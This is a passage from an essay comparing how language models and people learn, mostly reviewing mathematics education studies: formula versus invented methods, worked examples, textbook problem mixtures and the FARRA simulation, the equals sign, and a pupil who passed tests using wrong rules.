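Blind people can learn about colour from words, but this doesn't show that a language model can learn about it from text alone, because blind people have much more than words to work with. They know from touch what it is for an object to have a property such as roughness, which gives them a pattern for thinking about colour. They can ask questions and find out when they have misunderstood. Like the well-informed readers of the heart text, they use what they already know to fill in what nobody has told them. They also start life with a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model starts with random parameters.

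Their failures are an equally poor guide to what models can't do. Half of a group of blind adults didn't say that bananas are yellow, but a large language model can state far more obscure facts. One difference is the amount of language. Someone who listened to speech nonstop for 80 years, at 150 words a minute, would hear about 6.3 billion words. Olmo 3's pretraining used hundreds of times as many. With that much text, a model can pick up isolated facts that come up too rarely in conversation for most people to learn.

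The evidence counts against two general principles behind the argument that text prediction caps understanding. One is that a learner who knows something only through words can learn only how people use those words. Blind people's reasoning about the island objects is a counterexample, because they applied an understanding of colour to things nobody had ever talked about. A defender of the principle could restrict it to learners without any senses at all, but would then need to explain how touch or hearing makes colour understandable, and Locke would deny that either does.

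The pupils in Chi's experiment all received the same sentences in the same order, but only some formed a working model of the heart. So the other principle, that the form of the input determines how deeply a learner can understand it, isn't true of learners in general.

A language model in pretraining resembles the pupils who read without prompts, since it never has to write an explanation between one token and the next. Unlike those pupils, it has to predict each sentence before seeing it, and a model that has worked out what the septum does should better predict what follows "because the wall has a hole". Writing out an explanation can also help a model use what it has learned, as writing down the middle step did in Abreu's invented world. But that model wrote the step while answering, after it had learned the facts, whereas Chi's pupils explained the text while learning it.

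## What mathematics students learn from exercises and textbooks

Chi's pupils learned more from the same text when they had to do more with it. Researchers can test this idea more closely with mathematics exercises, by writing versions of the same problem that require different amounts of thought. They can also change which problems pupils practise, to find out how much of the learning depends on the examples.

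### One exercise in two forms

Four matches make a square. In a row of squares where neighbours share a side, each new square needs only three more matches. How many matches does a row of 50 squares need?

A typical textbook gives the formula *y* = 3*x* + 1 for the number of matches *y* needed to make a row of *x* squares. It works through an example, such as 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 matches for four squares, and then asks about 50 squares. The student replaces *x* with 50 and gets 151. Another version of the exercise gives only the question. The student might draw a few squares, count 4, 7 and 10 matches, and work out that 50 squares need three matches each, plus one more to complete the first square.

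Johan Lithner, a Swedish researcher in mathematics education, distinguishes *algorithmic* or imitative reasoning from *creative mathematical reasoning*. In the first, students follow a method they were given or have memorised, and they can succeed without thinking about why it works. In the second, they construct a method that is new to them, or reconstruct one they have forgotten, and can give mathematical reasons why it should work. The method can be modest, and others may have found it before.

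A student who is given the formula can get every answer right without knowing what the 3 and the 1 stand for. This is a shortcut, like the look-up that networks learned on the road maps. *Gaining Mathematical Understanding* (Jonsson, Granberg and Lithner, 2020) reports three experiments with 270 Swedish upper secondary students that tested how this shortcut affects learning.

In the first experiment, 137 students with an average age of 17 practised 14 kinds of problem for four minutes each. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise with or without formulas. The second group sometimes had to write a formula themselves. After each attempt, a computer showed both groups the correct number, but it never showed the second group a formula.

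A week later, both groups took the same test. Some problems were the practised ones with new numbers. Others used the same idea but needed a different formula, so they tested transfer as defined here. For example, if the row consists of rectangles two matches long and one match high, joined at their short sides, each new rectangle adds five matches and the formula becomes *y* = 5*x* + 1. Knowing where the 3 and the 1 in *y* = 3*x* + 1 came from helps a student find this formula, but only remembering the old one doesn't.

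| Test problem | Practised with formulas | Practised without formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Practised kind, write the formula | 8% | 20% |
| Practised kind, find the number | 26% | 42% |
| Transfer, write the formula | 12% | 19% |
| Transfer, find the number | 27% | 35% |

The students who had practised with a formula in front of them were less likely to be able to write it down a week later. Part of this gap may have arisen because people tend to do better when a test resembles their practice, and the test, which supplied no formulas, was more like the other group's practice. An earlier study by the same research group tried to separate the effect of this resemblance from the effect of working to construct a method. The effort of constructing a method had a much larger effect (1.34 standard deviations, against 0.27 for the resemblance).

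In the second experiment, 51 students practised some problems with formulas and, a few hours later, others without. On a multiple-choice test afterwards, they scored higher after practising without formulas, with 55% against 48% on the kinds of problem they had practised and 53% against 46% on transfer problems. But everyone had done the practice without formulas last, so it may have been fresher in their minds. In the third experiment, some of the 82 students practised in the opposite order, which made no detectable difference. On a test of only transfer problems, with written answers, the students scored 36% after practising without formulas and 26% after practising with them.

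Constructing a method improved transfer by 7 to 10 percentage points across the experiments. That is a useful gain from less than an hour of practice, but students still failed to solve most of the transfer problems whenever they had to write their own answers.

School exercises mostly take the other form. Jonsson and colleagues cite a survey of mathematics textbooks from 12 countries, in which students could solve 79% of the tasks by following a supplied procedure and another 13% by adjusting one slightly. Only 9% required them to construct any of the method themselves. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

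The group given the formula had more information but learned less, so a lack of data can't explain the result. A better explanation is that students with the formula didn't need to think about the matches. In an eye-tracking study by some of the same researchers, students who practised with supplied methods paid less attention to the information that could have helped them understand the problem.

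### The same exercises, different students

Some students who were given a formula still gained understanding. In the first experiment, Jonsson and colleagues also measured the students' working memory and abstract reasoning. Among those who practised with formulas, the half who scored higher on these measures found the right number in 41% of the transfer problems, compared with 13% for the other half.

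This 28-point gap between students who had done the same exercises is much larger than the 8-point gap between the two forms of practice. The comparison may somewhat understate the effect exercises can have, because these lasted under an hour and the students had been developing differently for 17 years. It is still evidence against the idea that the form of a task determines how deeply a learner will understand it.

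The effect of changing a task's form may also depend on the student. In *Creative Mathematical Reasoning*, Jonsson, Mossegård and colleagues (2022) returned to the data from the first experiment and examined a questionnaire about how much students enjoy effortful thinking. Enjoyment predicted test scores in the group that had constructed its own methods, but not in the group that had received formulas. Perhaps exercises that need only substitution give students who enjoy effortful thinking no chance to do it. The finding is tentative because each group had only about 70 students.

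There is also a hint that constructing methods helps some students less than others. In the second experiment, students in the lower half for memory and reasoning scored 29% on transfer problems after practising without formulas and 33% after practising with them, while those in the upper half scored 69% and 58%. Each figure comes from only four problems per student, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers corrected for guessing. The first and third experiments didn't show it. Still, it is reasonable to worry about students who can't find a method at all.

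### When a supplied method helps

A *worked example* is a problem shown with its full step-by-step solution. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* (Stone, Fish and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research in which students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the problems unaided, especially when the material was new to them.

The usual explanation is *cognitive load theory*. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, and searching for a method uses up most of that capacity. Suppose a pupil who has never solved an equation wants to know how many squares 151 matches will make, so that 3*x* + 1 = 151. She tries 40 squares, which need 121 matches, then 60, which need 181, and then 50, which is correct, but she learns little about equations. A worked example would have shown her how to subtract 1 from both sides and then divide both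 by 3, and she could have spent her effort on understanding why those steps are allowed.

Stone and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 55 studies, which found that correct worked examples improved school pupils' mathematics more than examples containing mistakes or a mixture of the two. A beginner may not be able to find a mistake, or may remember it as the right method.

This research conflicts with Jonsson's experiments less than it seems to. The Swedish students already knew all the arithmetic they needed, and the researchers had tested the problems beforehand to make sure students could understand them. Those students could start building a method by counting matches, while a pupil new to algebra may not know enough to start.

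Students also do different things with the supplied method in the two kinds of study: they study a worked example, but they were given Jonsson's formula to use. Stone and colleagues tested how much this matters with 201 children aged four to six. The children all watched two videos in which an adult shares eight toy frogs with a stuffed panda. One adult deals out the frogs one at a time. The other skips turns and hands over several at once. In both videos, the adult and the panda end up with four frogs each. Some children then had to explain what one of the adults had done right, others had to explain what one had done wrong, and the rest only had to name the colours of the adults' shirts.

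Afterwards the children shared out toys themselves, first between two recipients and then among three, which the videos hadn't shown. Those who had explained either method shared more evenly than those who had named colours. The difference was clearest among the youngest children on the hardest trials. Since everybody had watched the same videos, the benefit came from what the children had to do next. (The questions may also have given something away, because being asked what an adult did wrong tells a child that something was wrong.)

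Students can also study a given method and still have room to invent their own. *Let's be rational* (2022) reports on a pre-algebra course built around strategies that students invent. Adding worked examples, with prompts to explain them, helped students improve more at placing fractions on a number line.

Teachers can also combine the two by letting students attempt a problem before teaching them the method. Students might try to invent a measure of how consistent a footballer's scoring is, for example, and then have a lesson on the standard deviation. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies of this order of teaching. Students who tried the problem first scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations higher than students who had the lesson first, enough to move someone from the middle of the class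 to above about 64% of it. Among pupils in the second to fifth grades, however, the results tended to favour having the lesson first.

Most students in these studies don't discover the standard method during their attempt. The attempt seems to help by showing them what a good method would have to do, so they notice more in the lesson. Jonsson's students had no lesson afterwards, so those who failed to construct a method gained little beyond a list of right answers.

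Giving students a method therefore helps most when they know too little to make a sensible attempt on their own, and when they have to study the method rather than just apply it. Having them construct a method works better once they know enough to get started. The same exercise can be too hard for one student and mechanical for another, much as the heart text with gaps helped only readers who already knew the subject.

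### Which problems come up

In 1978, 24% of American eighth-graders correctly estimated 12/13 + 7/8 as 2 when choosing among 1, 2, 19 and 21. Both fractions are nearly 1, so their sum is nearly 2. In 2014, the figure was 27%. The most popular answers in 1978 were 19, the sum of the numerators, and 21, the sum of the denominators.

Siegler, Im and colleagues, in *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*, argue that errors like these come partly from the mixture of problems in textbooks. Their best example is multiplication. To multiply two fractions, you multiply the tops and multiply the bottoms:

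3/5 × 1/4 = 3/20

3/5 × 1/5 = 3/25

The procedure for multiplying fractions is the same whether or not the denominators (the bottom numbers) match. Yet in a 2013 study, sixth- and eighth-graders got 58% of multiplications right when the denominators differed and only 37% when they were equal. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic*, Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler compare these results with three American textbook series, in which multiplications with unequal denominators made up 29% of the fraction problems and those with equal denominators made up 1%.

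By contrast, about half of the addition and subtraction problems in those books have equal denominators. For these, the correct procedure is to keep the denominator and add or subtract the numerators, so 3/5 + 4/5 = 7/5. Pupils who use the same procedure for multiplication get 3/5 × 4/5 = 12/5, which is wrong because three-fifths of 4/5 must be less than 4/5.

### A program that learns from the textbook

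In 2017, Braithwaite, Pyke and Siegler wrote a program called FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations) to test whether the mixture of problems could produce such errors. It contains the correct procedures for fraction arithmetic, plus copies that don't specify which operation they are for. One copy amounts to "keep the denominator and operate on the numerators". The program doesn't represent what a fraction is or how large an answer should be.

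When FARRA receives a problem, it picks a procedure partly at random, favouring those that have worked on problems with similar features. A right answer strengthens the chosen procedure more than a wrong one does.

As a simplified example, suppose a procedure gains one point for each right answer, and the program has correctly solved 50 additions and two multiplications with equal denominators. On problems with equal denominators, "keep the denominator" then has 50 points and "multiply tops and bottoms" has two. The multiplication sign favours "multiply tops and bottoms", which has worked on many multiplications with unequal denominators. On 3/5 × 4/5, the sign therefore favours "multiply tops and bottoms" while the equal denominators favour "keep the denominator", and the program often chooses wrongly. This conflict doesn't arise on 3/5 × 1/4, because the denominators differ.

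The researchers gave FARRA 659 problems from one textbook series, in the order they appear, and ran it as 1,000 simulated students who differed in how fast they learned and how randomly they chose. They then gave it the test from the 2013 study. Siegler and colleagues report that it got 52% right overall, the same as the pupils. On multiplication it scored 62% with unequal denominators and 40% with equal ones. It also made particular mistakes about as often as the pupils did (a correlation of 0.88).

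This shows that a learner with no understanding of fractions could make the same mistakes as children after practising from their textbooks. It doesn't prove that children learn this way, since the programmers already knew the pattern of mistakes they wanted to explain.

The researchers also tried to improve FARRA's training. They tripled the number of problems, included every type equally often and chose better settings for how the program learns. Its score rose from 52% to 80%, but because they made all three changes together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the better balance. Even with plenty of balanced practice, FARRA still got a fifth of the answers wrong.

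### Do pupils notice the mixture?

In textbook exercises, fractions with equal denominators usually come with a plus sign, but teachers don't tell pupils this and no exercise tests it. Braithwaite and Siegler (2018), in *Children learn spurious associations in their math textbooks*, tested whether pupils learn the pattern. They gave sixth- and eighth-graders pairs of fractions such as 3/5 and 2/5 with the sign missing, and asked which operation was likely to go there. On other questions, they gave the sign and asked for two likely numbers.

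When the denominators were equal, pupils chose addition or subtraction more often than multiplication or division. When they had to supply numbers for an addition or subtraction, they usually wrote fractions with equal denominators, and for multiplication or division they usually wrote a fraction and a whole number. Textbooks tend to use the same pairings. The more often a fraction appeared in the textbooks, the more often pupils tended to write it (a correlation of 0.78). Babari, Rütsche and Schalk (2026) repeated and extended the study in *Learning spurious associations from mathematics textbooks*, and also concluded that children learn such associations from their textbooks.

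So the pupils had learned something their exercises never required, which fits poorly with the premise that learners gain only what a task demands. But it was a statistical habit with no mathematical basis, and many of them still couldn't multiply 3/5 by 4/5.

### What textbook counts cannot show

A match between textbooks and test results doesn't prove that one causes the other, partly because teachers may not use the problems in the book. Tian, Leib and colleagues (2022) checked this in *Biased Problem Distributions in Assignments Parallel Those in Textbooks* by collecting everything that 14 Pittsburgh-area teachers assigned over a school year. Five of the six imbalances the researchers had found in textbooks also appeared in the assignments.

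The pattern also holds for decimals. Tian, Braithwaite and Siegler, in *Distributions of Textbook Problems Predict Student Learning*, found that 95% of textbook additions and subtractions with decimals involve two decimals, as in 12.3 + 5.6, and 5% involve a decimal and a whole number, as in 5.61 + 23. For multiplication and division, problems with a decimal and a whole number are more common. In three sets of results, one of them 35 years old, pupils did worse on whichever kind was rarer in textbooks.

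Braithwaite and colleagues then wrote problems of both kinds, with the rarer kind needing no more arithmetic than the more common kind. The 92 pupils still got only 65% of additions right when one number was whole, compared with 93% when both were decimals with the same number of places. In multiplication, they did better when one number was whole (58%) than when both were decimals (49% with the same number of places and 40% with different numbers of places).

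But a problem type can be both rare and confusing. In 5.61 + 23, the whole number has no decimal point to line up with the one in 5.61. In multiplication, by contrast, a whole number makes it easier to work out where the point goes in the answer. Equal denominators may also mislead even pupils who have had perfectly balanced practice, because keeping the denominator is correct in addition. Textbook writers may leave out some problem types because they consider them trivial, or include others more often because those are easier to learn from.

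Only an experiment that changes the mixture of problems can distinguish between these explanations. Oppenzato ran one with 127 sixth- and seventh-grade pupils in *Rebalancing Fraction Arithmetic Practice*. Some pupils practised the usual textbook mixture, some equal numbers of each type, and some a mixture weighted towards the types that textbooks neglect.

Pupils who practised the opposite mixture improved more than the textbook group at multiplying fractions with equal denominators, and less at adding fractions with unequal ones. So the mixture affects what pupils learn, and extra practice at one type of problem can mean less improvement at another. The pupils with the balanced mixture improved more than the textbook group at multiplying a fraction by a whole number, which nobody in the experiment had practised. Perhaps balanced practice forces pupils to look at the sign, because they can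 no longer tell from the numbers which procedure to use. Variety also led Raventós's networks towards a general method, but a brief experiment with pupils can't show whether the reasons are similar.

### The meaning of the equals sign

In a 1999 study, most sixth-graders filled the gap in 8 + 4 = __ + 5 with 12 or 17. Adding the numbers before the equals sign gives 12, and adding all three numbers gives 17. The correct answer is 7, because the equals sign means that the two sides have the same value.

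A pupil who thinks the equals sign means "now write the answer" will get 4 + 5 = __ right every time, and so will a pupil who knows it means that the two sides are equal. Problems in this format can't distinguish the two ideas, just as worksheets with totals below 100 couldn't distinguish ordinary addition from addition that drops the hundreds. Siegler and colleagues report that only 5% of the problems in four American middle-school textbooks had operations on both sides of the equals sign.

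In *Benefits of Practicing 4 = 2 + 2* (2011), Nicole McNeil and colleagues had children of about eight practise addition either in the usual format, such as 9 + 8 = 17, or reversed, as 17 = 9 + 8. The children who practised the reversed format ended up understanding the equals sign better than those who practised the usual format or had no extra practice.

In 2015, McNeil and other colleagues randomly assigned second-graders to a standard workbook or to one with the same number of problems in more varied formats. Some problems in the varied workbook had the operation on the right, as in __ = 4 + 3, and others replaced the equals sign with the words "is the same amount as". The children who used it understood the equals sign better at the end than those who used the standard workbook, and still did five or six months later.

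Because children were assigned to groups at random, this is much better evidence than a count of textbook problems. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered, though, and the words "is the same amount as" come close to giving children the definition. The standard format also doesn't strictly limit what pupils can learn. Many adults who learned from ordinary textbooks understand the equals sign, and they may have got the idea from a teacher, from algebra or from balancing scales.

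### Passing with the wrong rules

Benny was a 12-year-old American whose school taught mathematics through booklets. Pupils worked through them at their own pace and moved on when they scored about 80% on a test, which an adult marked against an answer key. Benny was progressing faster than most, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils. The researcher Stanley Erlwanger talked to him about how he got his answers, and described the conversations in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973).

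Benny turned fractions into decimals by adding the numerator and denominator and putting in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He got 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, which didn't trouble him. He thought that .3 + .4 was .07, apparently because he counted the decimal places in both numbers, as you should in multiplication. He saw mathematics as a large collection of rules that somebody had made up, and his own task as finding the answers that matched the key.

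The tests scored answers, and a pupil can reach 80% with rules that work only some of the time. Suppose a pupil always puts the decimal point where it would go in addition. She gets .4 + .2 = .6, which is right, but .4 × .2 = .8, which should be .08. On a test with eight additions and two multiplications of this kind, she scores 80% and moves on.

Benny is a single case, but Braithwaite and colleagues observed these strategies in a group of pupils. They found that 25% relied mainly on the addition strategy for both operations, 4% relied on the multiplication strategy, and 21% mixed the two. Another 47% consistently used the right strategy for each operation. Many of the pupils had probably had similar lessons, since they came from just two schools, but nobody recorded exactly what each of them had practised.

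Neither a right answer nor a wrong one proves whether a student understands. Braithwaite and colleagues cite a study in which sixth- and eighth-graders said yes 95% of the time when asked whether sums such as 6 + 0.182 are more than 6. But in another study, more than half of seventh-graders got 6 + .32 wrong, most often writing .38. Unless the two groups were very different, many students must know that the total has to be more than 6 and still write .38.

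When pupils calculated aloud, they mentioned ideas such as place value or the size of the answer on only 6% of problems. They mentioned them far more often when asked to explain a solution. Pupils who relied on a single wrong strategy did so on 53% of the explanation tasks, and those who used correct strategies did so on 49%. Some of these pupils may have been repeating a phrase, because the researchers counted any reference to place value, even "put the one in the tenths place". Still, a test of calculation can miss things that pupils know but don't think to use.

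### Going beyond the exercise

Some learners find a better method than the exercise calls for. In a 1989 study that Siegler and colleagues describe, four- and five-year-olds added numbers by counting up from one, so for 2 + 9 they counted all the way to 11. The researchers gave them many more sums and told them after each one whether the answer was right. Counting from one already gave right answers, so the children didn't need a better method. Almost all of them still discovered that they could start at the larger number and count "10, 11", though some needed more than 200 sums.

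No child in the study tried a method that made no sense, such as counting the first number twice. SCADS, a computer model of this kind of learning, learns in much the same way as FARRA but also runs a simple check on each new method before trying it. It rejects any method that doesn't count each number exactly once. This check is an inductive bias that doesn't come from the mixture of sums.

FARRA has no such check for fractions, and many pupils seem either to lack one or not to use it. They often write 3/5 × 1/5 = 3/5, though they almost never write 3 × 5 = 3. Siegler and colleagues therefore recommend both balancing pupils' exercises and teaching them what an answer should look like. A pupil who checks that the product of two fractions below 1 is smaller than either fraction will reject 12/5 as the answer to 3/5 × 4/5, even if her textbook never included a problem like it.
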